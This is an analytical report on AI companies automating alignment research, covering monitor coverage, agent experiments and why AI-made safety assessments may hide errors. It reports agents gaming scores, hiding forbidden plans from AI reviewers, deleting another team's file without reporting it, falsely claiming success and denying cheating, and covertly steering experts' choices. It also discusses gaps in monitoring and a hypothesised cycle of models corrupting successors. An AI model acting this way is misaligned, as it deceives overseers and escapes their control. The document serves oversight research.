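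IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26 percent of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The exact figure therefore depends on a Claude model's judgement of work done by Claude models. However, the rise from less than 1 percent is so large that moderate errors wouldn't change the direction of the trend.

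An outside review also suggests that automation is well advanced. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### How much people review

Anthropic's engineers still look at much of Claude's work. The company says its Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. But no team of people could read everything that 30,000 agents do, so the company uses AI monitors to watch for dangerous behaviour. One kind checks actions before an agent takes them. In August 2026, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. Another kind reads transcripts of finished work and flags the suspicious ones, and people review a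 few of those.

Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts there are in total, so Pistillo and colleagues worked it out. The monitors flag about 100,000 a week, which is one or two in every thousand. The weekly total must therefore be between

100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million and 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million.

People review about 50 transcripts a week, or one in every one to two million.

Apollo's figure for OpenAI comes from a similar calculation. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months OpenAI monitored tens of millions of transcripts from its internal coding agents and passed about 1,000 to people. Many of those came from deliberate tests. If the total was between 10 and 100 million transcripts, people saw 0.001 to 0.01 percent of them. Apollo's headline claim that people review less than 0.01 percent of agent activity is cautious for Anthropic and near the upper end of the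 range for OpenAI.

The figure covers only dedicated safety reviews, not every time an engineer reads an agent's work, and for Anthropic it covers only the most-used internal platform. The monitors rank the 50 transcripts as the most urgent, so reviewers should learn far more from them than from 50 chosen at random. But this depends on AI choosing the right ones. People see them only after AI has filtered and summarised the flagged material, and Anthropic says it has not extensively tested the summaries or the human reviews. If the monitors miss a kind of misbehaviour, the reviewers will probably never see it.

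Reviewers could also fall behind in an emergency. At 50 transcripts a week, they would need almost two years to review 5,000 flagged ones, although they could presumably work faster if they had to. Even when people respond quickly, stopping an agent can take time. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

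### Who makes the decisions

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, choose which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. High-level planning is a very small part of what its agents produce. At Anthropic, Claude has already designed all the experiments in one alignment project, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the results.

The 26 percent figure doesn't show that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment, although the summary of Apollo's report treats it as a sign that they are. When Claude leads a task, people still request the work and approve the result, and the report later says that the decisions with the most serious consequences remain under human control. Apollo more plausibly expects companies to give up some of these decisions soon. Once AI does most of the other work, every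 decision that waits for a person holds up the rest, and a company that fears falling behind will want to remove the delay.

People can also lose influence over a decision they still formally make. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which AI agents advised people on research choices. Each agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time. A manager who approves a new model based on an assessment written largely by AI could be in much the same position. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must review and approve certain decisions as AI takes on more of the research, but has not yet said which ones.

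## What AI systems have achieved in alignment research so far

A plan to hand alignment research to AI depends on agents being good at it. In 2026 researchers, many of them at Anthropic, began to measure how good they are. Agents beat people on problems where a computer could score every attempt. There is much less evidence on whether they can choose what to study or work out how to measure it, and that evidence is less favourable.

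### Can a weak model supervise a stronger one?

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents ran an alignment project almost by themselves (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI smarter than they are. The experiment used two small open models, one about eight times the size of the other, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

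The weak model labels the training examples, making many mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels. At worst, the strong model ends up no better than its teacher. At best, it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. The researchers measured how much of this gap a method recovers:

(strong model's score with the method − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score after training on correct answers − weak model's score).

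Suppose the weak model gets 60 percent of the questions right, and the strong model would get 80 percent after training on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 65 percent has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best result recovered 23 percent. They then gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Each agent could train models, send its predictions to a server that returned a score, and share findings and code with the others. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents' best method recovered 97 percent. The effort cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

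The agents worked far more hours than the people. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. This may not matter to a company, which can easily buy agent hours, but the result doesn't show that an agent has better ideas than a researcher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that sheer volume might make up for a lack of research taste, the intuition for which ideas are likely to work.

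Besides choosing the problem and the scoring, people gave each agent a different rough direction, such as looking inside the model or changing the weight of each training example. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much as the people had. More detailed instructions made the results worse, as agents that had to follow a fixed workflow did less well than agents that could first try an idea in a small test and drop it if it failed.

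Some agents gamed the score. An agent could work out the correct answer to a question by changing its own answer and seeing whether the score went up. On a maths version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the cases it detected, but agents could also score their work as many times as they liked and keep whichever version happened to do best on that particular test, so the 97 percent figure is probably somewhat inflated.

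The agents' best method also worked on two tasks they had not used to develop it. It recovered 94 percent of the gap in maths and 47 percent in coding, about twice the best human result on the coding task. Their second-best method recovered 75 percent in maths but made the coding results worse.

The researchers then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had recovered 78 percent of the gap on the original task, but here it improved the score by only half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting the model's own opinion of each answer was too crude. They tried only one method, so others might still transfer. So far, the agents have solved a small version of the problem, but nobody has shown that their solution works on production models.

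### Repairing ten known faults

Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on the broader and more practical job of training common faults out of a model without making it less capable.

They chose ten faults. Four concern honesty: deception, hallucination (here, making claims that a source doesn't support), concealing uncertainty, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Two concern misuse: jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads. The other four are power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

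For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, tested the model on three to five benchmarks, and then tried again. They could not train on benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third, its ordinary average is 57 percent but its geometric mean is 40 percent. If a method makes no improvement on even one benchmark, its overall score is zero, so agents had little reason to concentrate on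 the easiest benchmarks.

The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Most also appeared in tests with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke misbehaviour and another rates the response.

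Using several benchmarks was essential, because agents given only one learned to beat it without fixing the fault it tested. When they worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, their best method closed 71 percent of the gap on it. On two other tests of the same fault, the method closed 2 percent of the gap on one and made the model 12 percent worse on the other.

The training had some side effects. The researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions, but Chen and colleagues note that their check could miss a drop of about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten cases suggests that the training made the models worse at following instructions.

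### The comparison with human researchers

The agents' methods also beat those of 28 safety researchers, who spent up to eight hours on each idea and covered seven of the ten faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for the human ideas.

That contrast is between the agents' best methods and the average of six human proposals. When Anthropic compared the best of each, Claude was only 20 percent ahead. The people also never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, whereas the agents submitted roughly 150 scored methods for each fault. The geometric mean especially penalizes untested ideas, because failing on one benchmark reduces the whole score to zero. Chen and colleagues see the result as a case for dividing the work rather than as a direct contest.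 People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find.

More surprisingly, 30 further runs in which agents started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which they chose their own direction. The agents had to try the researcher's idea faithfully before changing or abandoning it. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't help either. The agents began with a wider range of methods but had converged after about 20 attempts.

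The agents still relied on human research. Every run began with a survey of published work, and 98 percent of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy built on the known technique of training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When people had already defined the fault, built the tests and published possible remedies, an additional idea from a researcher brought no measurable improvement.

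### A weaker Claude aligns a stronger one

The same paper reports the closest experiment so far to a real round of bootstrapping. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to align. This version was slightly more capable than Sonnet and had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could write training examples but not invent new training methods. Petri scored each attempt on ten safety problems at once.

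In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet's solution used about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure.

This is an impressive result on a current production model, and much stronger evidence than the failed transfer in April. But Sonnet optimized directly for the score used in the final comparison, while Anthropic's training must also address many problems the audit doesn't cover, such as political bias. The early Opus had also already learned from some alignment-related data. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive the long training on other tasks production models usually get. And the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general capabilities index, so the result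 is limited evidence about a successor far more capable than its teacher.

In week-long runs on two large open models, agents found an easy way to raise safety scores. On one model, the highest-scoring version reached 48 points, against 22 for the best version the researchers accepted. They rejected the higher-scoring version because it had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. They had expected this and built in a check, without which the agents would have delivered a less useful model with a much better safety score.

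### Faults that have no benchmark

Chen and colleagues name three ways in which this approach could fail. The most serious involves faults that are rare or unknown. Nobody has written a benchmark for a fault that first appears in the newest models, or for one that seemed too minor to test for in weaker models, so agents have no score to improve. An AI company that leaves alignment to future models is counting on them to deal with these faults.

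The researchers suggest training a model to predict the next generation's faults from those of earlier generations. They would also like a tool that turns a few examples of a new fault into a realistic test, which could save time once someone has noticed a problem. Neither proposal has produced results yet, and the predictions would probably be least reliable for faults unlike any in earlier models.

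Their second concern is that alignment could improve more slowly than abilities that are easier to measure. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour, but some faults may appear only after a model has worked for days, so tests for those faults would take much longer.

Cheating by the agents is another concern. A monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to get a better score by chance, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on agents writing down their intentions, so it might miss more determined cheating.

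### When the task is to design the test

If agents could build good benchmarks, people would not have to find every fault first. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), from Meta and several universities, studied this in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They had the model Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks of AI research skills and revise them over ten rounds, using other models' results and criticism from AI judges. They then gave the best version to Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in building or revising it.

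Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, which is too easy to show where strong models still fall short. The researchers also asked the agent for a benchmark on judging whether a paper's authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version built from a one-sentence brief, and 65.9 when people wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material. For a benchmark on avoiding research ideas that have already failed, detailed direction lowered the score less, from 90.7 to 84.4.

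A low score doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because models also score low on broken questions. The AI judges were meant to catch broken questions, and they found some serious flaws, including a draft whose supporting files gave away the answers. But all the judges ran on the same model as the agent that built the benchmarks. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and the score of 98 comes from a single run on a subject the agent chose itself.

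Even so, comparing this result with the August paper suggests when human direction is useful. It made no measurable difference when agents had a fixed set of benchmarks to improve on, but it helped when they had to decide what a good benchmark would be. Li and colleagues expect the need for human direction to shrink as models improve.

### Choosing the next step

Researchers also have to decide what to try next, often without a score to guide them. Anthropic tested how well Claude models do this, using its researchers' real sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

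At moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly, suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had improved this to 64 percent. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. This low figure also suggests that the judge wasn't simply favouring other Claude models.

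A research team can't tell in advance which kind of moment it is in. If researchers go astray in a fraction *p* of cases, a model with these success rates would make the better choice in

0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

of them. This exceeds one half only if *p* is greater than about 68 percent. Both sets of moments were hand-picked, and the calculation ignores how much better each choice was, so 68 percent is only a rough guide. It does suggest that these models were more useful for offering a second opinion to a researcher who was stuck than for taking over the decisions. Anthropic has released more capable models since April, and they may well do better.

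Progress was much faster when the goal was fixed. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These multiples depend on how inefficient the original program was, but they are all measured against the same one.

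### How often agents need help

OpenAI has data on how well agents perform in everyday research, most of which is not about alignment. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, for both easier and harder tasks, but agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

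People intervened in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks, but an intervention could be a brief correction or a rescue of a failing task, so the figure doesn't show how much work people still did. OpenAI also excluded tasks with unclear outcomes, which makes the success rates more trustworthy but removes many of the cases where it is hardest to tell whether research has gone well.

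The agents in the April experiment worked for hundreds of hours without this kind of help, probably in part because they got feedback on each attempt from a server. In ordinary research, a person often has to provide that feedback.

### From scored problems to the rest of alignment

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments and training particular models from conceptual research on what alignment should aim for and how to measure it. Designing benchmarks is often the hardest part of experimental work, but he groups it with conceptual research because he can easily imagine AI automating everything else first. The results so far fit his division well. Agents are already good at finding ways to raise a score that people have chosen carefully, and AI companies have good reason to use them for that now.

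Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision because it might extend this success to research that has no clear score. If agents found a method that worked across many subjects, people could use it to train models to judge such research. The half-point gain on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that agents are still far from finding one.

Until someone finds such a method, there is little evidence that agents can do the unscored part of alignment research well. This lack of evidence matters because AI-made research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026).

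## Why mistakes in AI-made safety research can go unnoticed

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute, is about research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that nobody notices. It leaves aside sabotage by a scheming agent. It also leaves aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next model, because the company would then at least know it had failed.

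### How a wrong assessment survives

The company ultimately needs an overall safety assessment of the next model. The estimated risk has to be low, and it also has to be calibrated. Calibration means that if the company estimates a 1 percent chance of scheming for each of a hundred models, about one of them should turn out to be scheming.

No test measures alignment directly. Researchers who make models more capable can train a model, score it on a benchmark and adjust the training. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it that chance. They use indirect tests instead, such as checking whether a model is honest in invented situations, looking for signs of deception in its internal activity, or trying a new method on a weaker, safer model.

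Someone has to judge what the results of a safety experiment mean. For example, a method that removes a fault from a small model might not remove a similar fault from a large one. Bowkis and colleagues call this kind of judgement a hard-to-supervise task, meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement errs in systematic ways. Hardly anyone could write exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people are nearly always right about buses, so developers can train a model on their answers. A model trained on answers that people tend to get wrong learns their mistakes too, and reviewers are unlikely to object because they tend to make the same mistakes.

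Human research has errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Physicists corrected the error because they kept testing their ideas, and believing in the aether did no harm in the meantime. Psychologists correct their errors less well because their hypotheses are harder to test.

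Alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct their mistakes. The programmers can undo a bad repair to the booking code, but an AI company that accepts a bad safety assessment may discover the error only after deployment, once a misaligned model has done something irreversible. Carlsmith draws the same contrast with capabilities research, where a flawed training run wastes time and money but researchers can try again.

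This part of the argument is much stronger for future models than for present ones. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write down what they intend or deceive people in obvious ways. Companies can still learn from their mistakes with these models, but the lessons may not apply to a model that is better at research than they are, which is the kind they expect to solve the problem.

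### Five reasons AI-made errors are harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that people will find it harder to spot mistakes in AI-made research than in human research, even if human researchers make the same kinds of mistake.

Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes only the errors that reviewers notice. For example, reviewers might always object to a missing comparison group but seldom check for test questions that resemble the training data. Agents would learn to include the comparison group but might keep using such questions. Human researchers want approval too, but nobody trains them on it so directly. The problem may get worse as reviewers tire. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention,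 and warns that poor oversight could then feed back into training.

Agents also make mistakes that human researchers are unlikely to make, so a reviewer might not look for them. For example, an agent testing whether a model schemes might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. That file name is easy to fix once somebody notices it, but subtler clues might be harder to find and remove. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from slight clues, so a model could work out that it is being tested because an agent wrote the test, even if a person would find nothing suspicious in it.

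Human researchers differ in training and outlook, but copies of one agent share the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and training data, so they may all rely on the same false assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all depend on one theory of how agents behave, the persona selection model. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong. Similarly, if an agent designs a flawed measure of alignment, the flaw affects every later study that tries to improve scores on that measure.

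The amount of research alone makes mistakes harder to notice. An assessment based on 20 experiments has 190 pairs that might share a hidden assumption, and one based on 2,000 has almost two million. Checking every pair wouldn't be enough, since three or more results can depend on one another even when no two of them do. Reviewers also have less time for each result as the number of results grows, and at Anthropic they already read only a tiny fraction of what agents do.

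Finally, aligning a superintelligence might require arguments that people can't follow. An agent might learn from a huge number of examples that a certain pattern inside a model tends to come before deception, but be unable to give a reason that a person could check. This is the most speculative of the five reasons because nobody knows whether a solution to alignment would be beyond human understanding, whereas companies already train agents on approval and build them with shared weights.

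### Checking how the work came about

People rarely judge work only by reading it. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output, such as a paper, and evaluating the process that produced it. A manager's code review may catch accidental bugs but miss those an employee has hidden. The review can still be good enough if the manager has reason to believe the employee isn't hiding any. Similarly, people who can't fully check an AI agent's research could study how it behaves across many tasks, or examine its internal activity to find out what it is trying to do.

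Checking an agent's intentions is a good answer to part of the problem, because it could reveal an agent that flatters its reviewers or cheats, and it doesn't require anyone to understand every argument. But Carlsmith notes that people have much better evidence about their colleagues' motives than about an AI's. Good motives also don't prevent mistakes. An agent that sincerely tries to help, and has learned its reviewers' blind spots, would pass the check and still produce a wrong assessment.

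### Ten tests that share a flaw

Even if every result is sound in itself, people can go wrong when they combine the results. Suppose a company runs ten tests on a new model. A safe model has a 0.9 chance of passing each test, and an unsafe one has a 0.3 chance. Each pass is therefore three times as likely if the model is safe. If the tests are independent, ten passes favour safety by

3^10 = 59,049 to 1.

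A company that initially thought the model was as likely to be safe as unsafe would now put the chance that it is unsafe below 1 in 59,000.

Now add a 5 percent chance that the tests share a flaw that makes every model pass all of them. Perhaps one agent wrote all ten, and models can recognise its style and behave well. The chance of ten passes becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.381 for a safe model, and

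0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3^10 ≈ 0.050 for an unsafe one.

Ten passes then favour safety by only about 7.6 to 1, which leaves about a 12 percent chance that the model is unsafe. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared flaw, because without it an unsafe model would hardly ever pass ten times in a row.

More tests of the same kind don't help:

| Tests passed, with no failures | Odds of safety if independent | Odds with a 5% chance of a shared flaw | Chance the model is unsafe, given that possible flaw |
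|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 11.7 to 1 | 8% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 | 12% |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 23% |

After about five tests, each further pass weakens the case for safety. Even a safe model should fail occasionally, so a long perfect record suggests that the tests share a flaw. Nine passes and one failure would be much stronger evidence, favouring safety by about 2,800 to 1, because the failure shows that the tests don't have this flaw. Reducing the chance of a shared flaw would also help. If it were 1 percent instead of 5, ten passes would leave about a 3 percent chance that the model is unsafe.

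A company can look for such a flaw by running the same tests on a model it deliberately trained to be misaligned. If that model also passes, the company learns very little from the tests. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed this check, because they couldn't distinguish production models from deliberately misaligned ones such as "Hacker-Opus". For tests like those, a 5 percent chance of a shared flaw seems too low.

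Pieces of real evidence also depend on each other in more complicated ways than ten identical tests do. Safety engineers have proposed mapping these dependencies in networks of probabilities, but a network can include only the dependencies somebody has thought of. The dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

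An agent could instead choose a few key papers for people to combine, which would make the arithmetic easier but require people to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent produce a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. A separate agent would then try to predict the original research's conclusions from the new studies alone, and the accuracy of its predictions would show how much the studies had captured. People would have far less to check, but if the original research shared a false assumption, the new studies could reproduce it perfectly.

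### How often agents cheat

The newest figures on cheating vary widely between models. The security start-up Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

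Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Anyone who checked only the free space would have thought the agent had done well.

The low rates at OpenAI and Anthropic show that frequent cheating isn't inevitable, which is good news for companies that want to automate alignment research. But even at 0.8 percent, a company that gave its agents 10,000 similar tasks would get about 80 results that involved cheating. The rate also excludes honest mistakes, and it may be higher when a task is too difficult. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures for two earlier models on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely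 claimed to have finished 29 percent of the time. Some alignment problems may be impossible as stated, and a researcher who admitted this would be more useful than one who reported a solution.

Cheating can also make a model look better than it is without anyone noticing. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without an instruction against cheating, the models passed on 41.5 percent of attempts but solved the task honestly on only 26.1 percent. In the other passes they cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs it examined from a cybersecurity benchmark. The two audits counted cheating differently, so missed cheating may not explain the whole difference.

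Kouremetis then told the models exactly what he prohibited and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. This reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But four models cheated more, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test. Researchers who forbid the kinds of cheating they know about may be left with kinds they haven't thought to look for.

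Asking the agent isn't a reliable check either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models that the UK AI Security Institute tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

### When experts adopt an agent's view

Companies say that people will keep making the important decisions while agents do the work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes how the company tested this claim, in the trial where people chose their agent's favoured option 86 percent of the time. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 professionals who specialise in working out causes from data. Each worked with Claude to estimate whether an advice service had made a fictional cooperative's farms more productive, and then recommended whether to expand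 or end the service.

The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the agent's hidden instructions required it to stay honest and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

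Participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with about half the time if it had had no influence. Many gave up a view they already held, and participants were 53 percentage points more likely to switch sides when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, neither experience nor education reliably protected people from this influence.

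Both options were reasonable every time, so the result doesn't show that experts accept bad advice. Following a competent assistant on a close call can be sensible. The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's lean on that question shifted the recommendation by an estimated 17 percentage points, which could be chance. In a further analysis, though, the agent's leans on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their plan for the analysis only after 17 participants had started.

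A safety assessment depends on many close decisions like these. Agents that test models already influence which behaviours to look for, what situations to set up and how to present the results. An agent could bias the whole assessment without saying anything false, and the people who signed it might believe that they had made up their own minds. If several teams used the same model, they might all reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation. In the ten-test example, this would be another shared flaw.

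Avoiding AI would cause other problems. 凤凰网 reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. This is strong evidence that agents can prevent the ordinary errors people make. But somebody had to recognise those flaws to count them, so the comparison is weak evidence about errors nobody knows how to recognise.

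People also follow advice that is bad for them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people an AI adviser for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers covertly promoted a worse option. They shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, and at least three-quarters of participants still called them helpful. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, so safety researchers might do better, but they would also face much harder questions.

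Two suggested remedies are for agents to give the best case for both options and to ask what a person thinks before offering a view. The second could help, since Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people agree with an AI more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. But many participants switched sides, which suggests that forming a view first gives only partial protection.

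### Training on tasks that people can check

If training an agent on people's judgements would teach it the wrong lessons, developers could instead train it on related tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. Suppose a company wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that the company might train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. These predictions are easy to score, and an agent that makes them well may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do.

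The training can be no better than the tests. If the tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the results of poor tests. People also can't tell whether the skill has carried over unless they can judge the experiments that the agent designs, and they chose this approach because they can't judge them reliably.

Carlsmith proposes gathering evidence in steps. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train a model on level one and test it on level two. If it does well, they have some reason to expect that a model trained on level two would also do well on level three. This is probably the best evidence available without a theory of generalization, which Pachocki says researchers don't have. But the prediction about level three is still a guess, which fails if something important changes between the levels people can grade and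 those they can't.

Some people hope that training models on a wide enough range of checkable tasks will also make them good at tasks that are hard to check. Models already write well, for example, although good writing has no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models on those judgements directly. Success at writing therefore doesn't show that a model will learn to do well where human judgement is poor. A better test would give a model the early records of a research project that finished after the model's training data ends, have it continue the project, and compare its conclusions with what the original researchers found.

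### Using AI to help with the checking

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate well alone. One approach is to divide a difficult question into easier ones. Another is to have two AI systems debate a claim, so that a person needs to judge only the point on which the dispute depends.

Dividing a safety assessment into parts still leaves questions on which experts may disagree, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. The division is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

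The separate answers then have to be combined. Debate works well for an argument in which each step follows from the ones before, because a single false step is enough to reject the conclusion. But a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods don't handle this satisfactorily. In the ten-test example, a debate could confirm that the model passed each test, but a person who then treated the ten passes as independent would still be far too confident.

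Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because he is interested in research at the level of top human experts, which people should find much easier to evaluate than the work of a superintelligence. He also points out that companies need better ways to evaluate AI's work in medicine, business and capabilities research, so they will put a lot of effort into developing them whether or not they care about alignment. He worries that these methods may arrive too late if AI progress is very fast, or may require models powerful enough to be at greater risk of scheming.

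*Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research to AI might seem fine at first and make people complacent. A company whose first few assessments turned out well would naturally check the next one less carefully, even though the models would by then be more capable and their research harder to judge.

### Faults that pass to the next model

The agents discussed so far have been trying to help. A misaligned agent doing the research could influence its successor's training to give it the same fault, and weaken the tests that would have revealed that fault. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle" because each model could do the same to the next, and each would be more capable than the last. They present the full cycle as a danger of handing over AI research, not as something that has already happened.

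A fault might also spread without any such plan. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If an agent that cheats helps to create or grade the next model's training tasks, it could reward cheating there too. The next model might then have a worse fault than the one that helped train it.

Scheming makes each of the proposed checks less reliable. A scheming model would behave well wherever people can check, and it could argue dishonestly in a debate or help another copy of itself win. It could also hold back its best ideas, which reviewers can't assess because they never see them.

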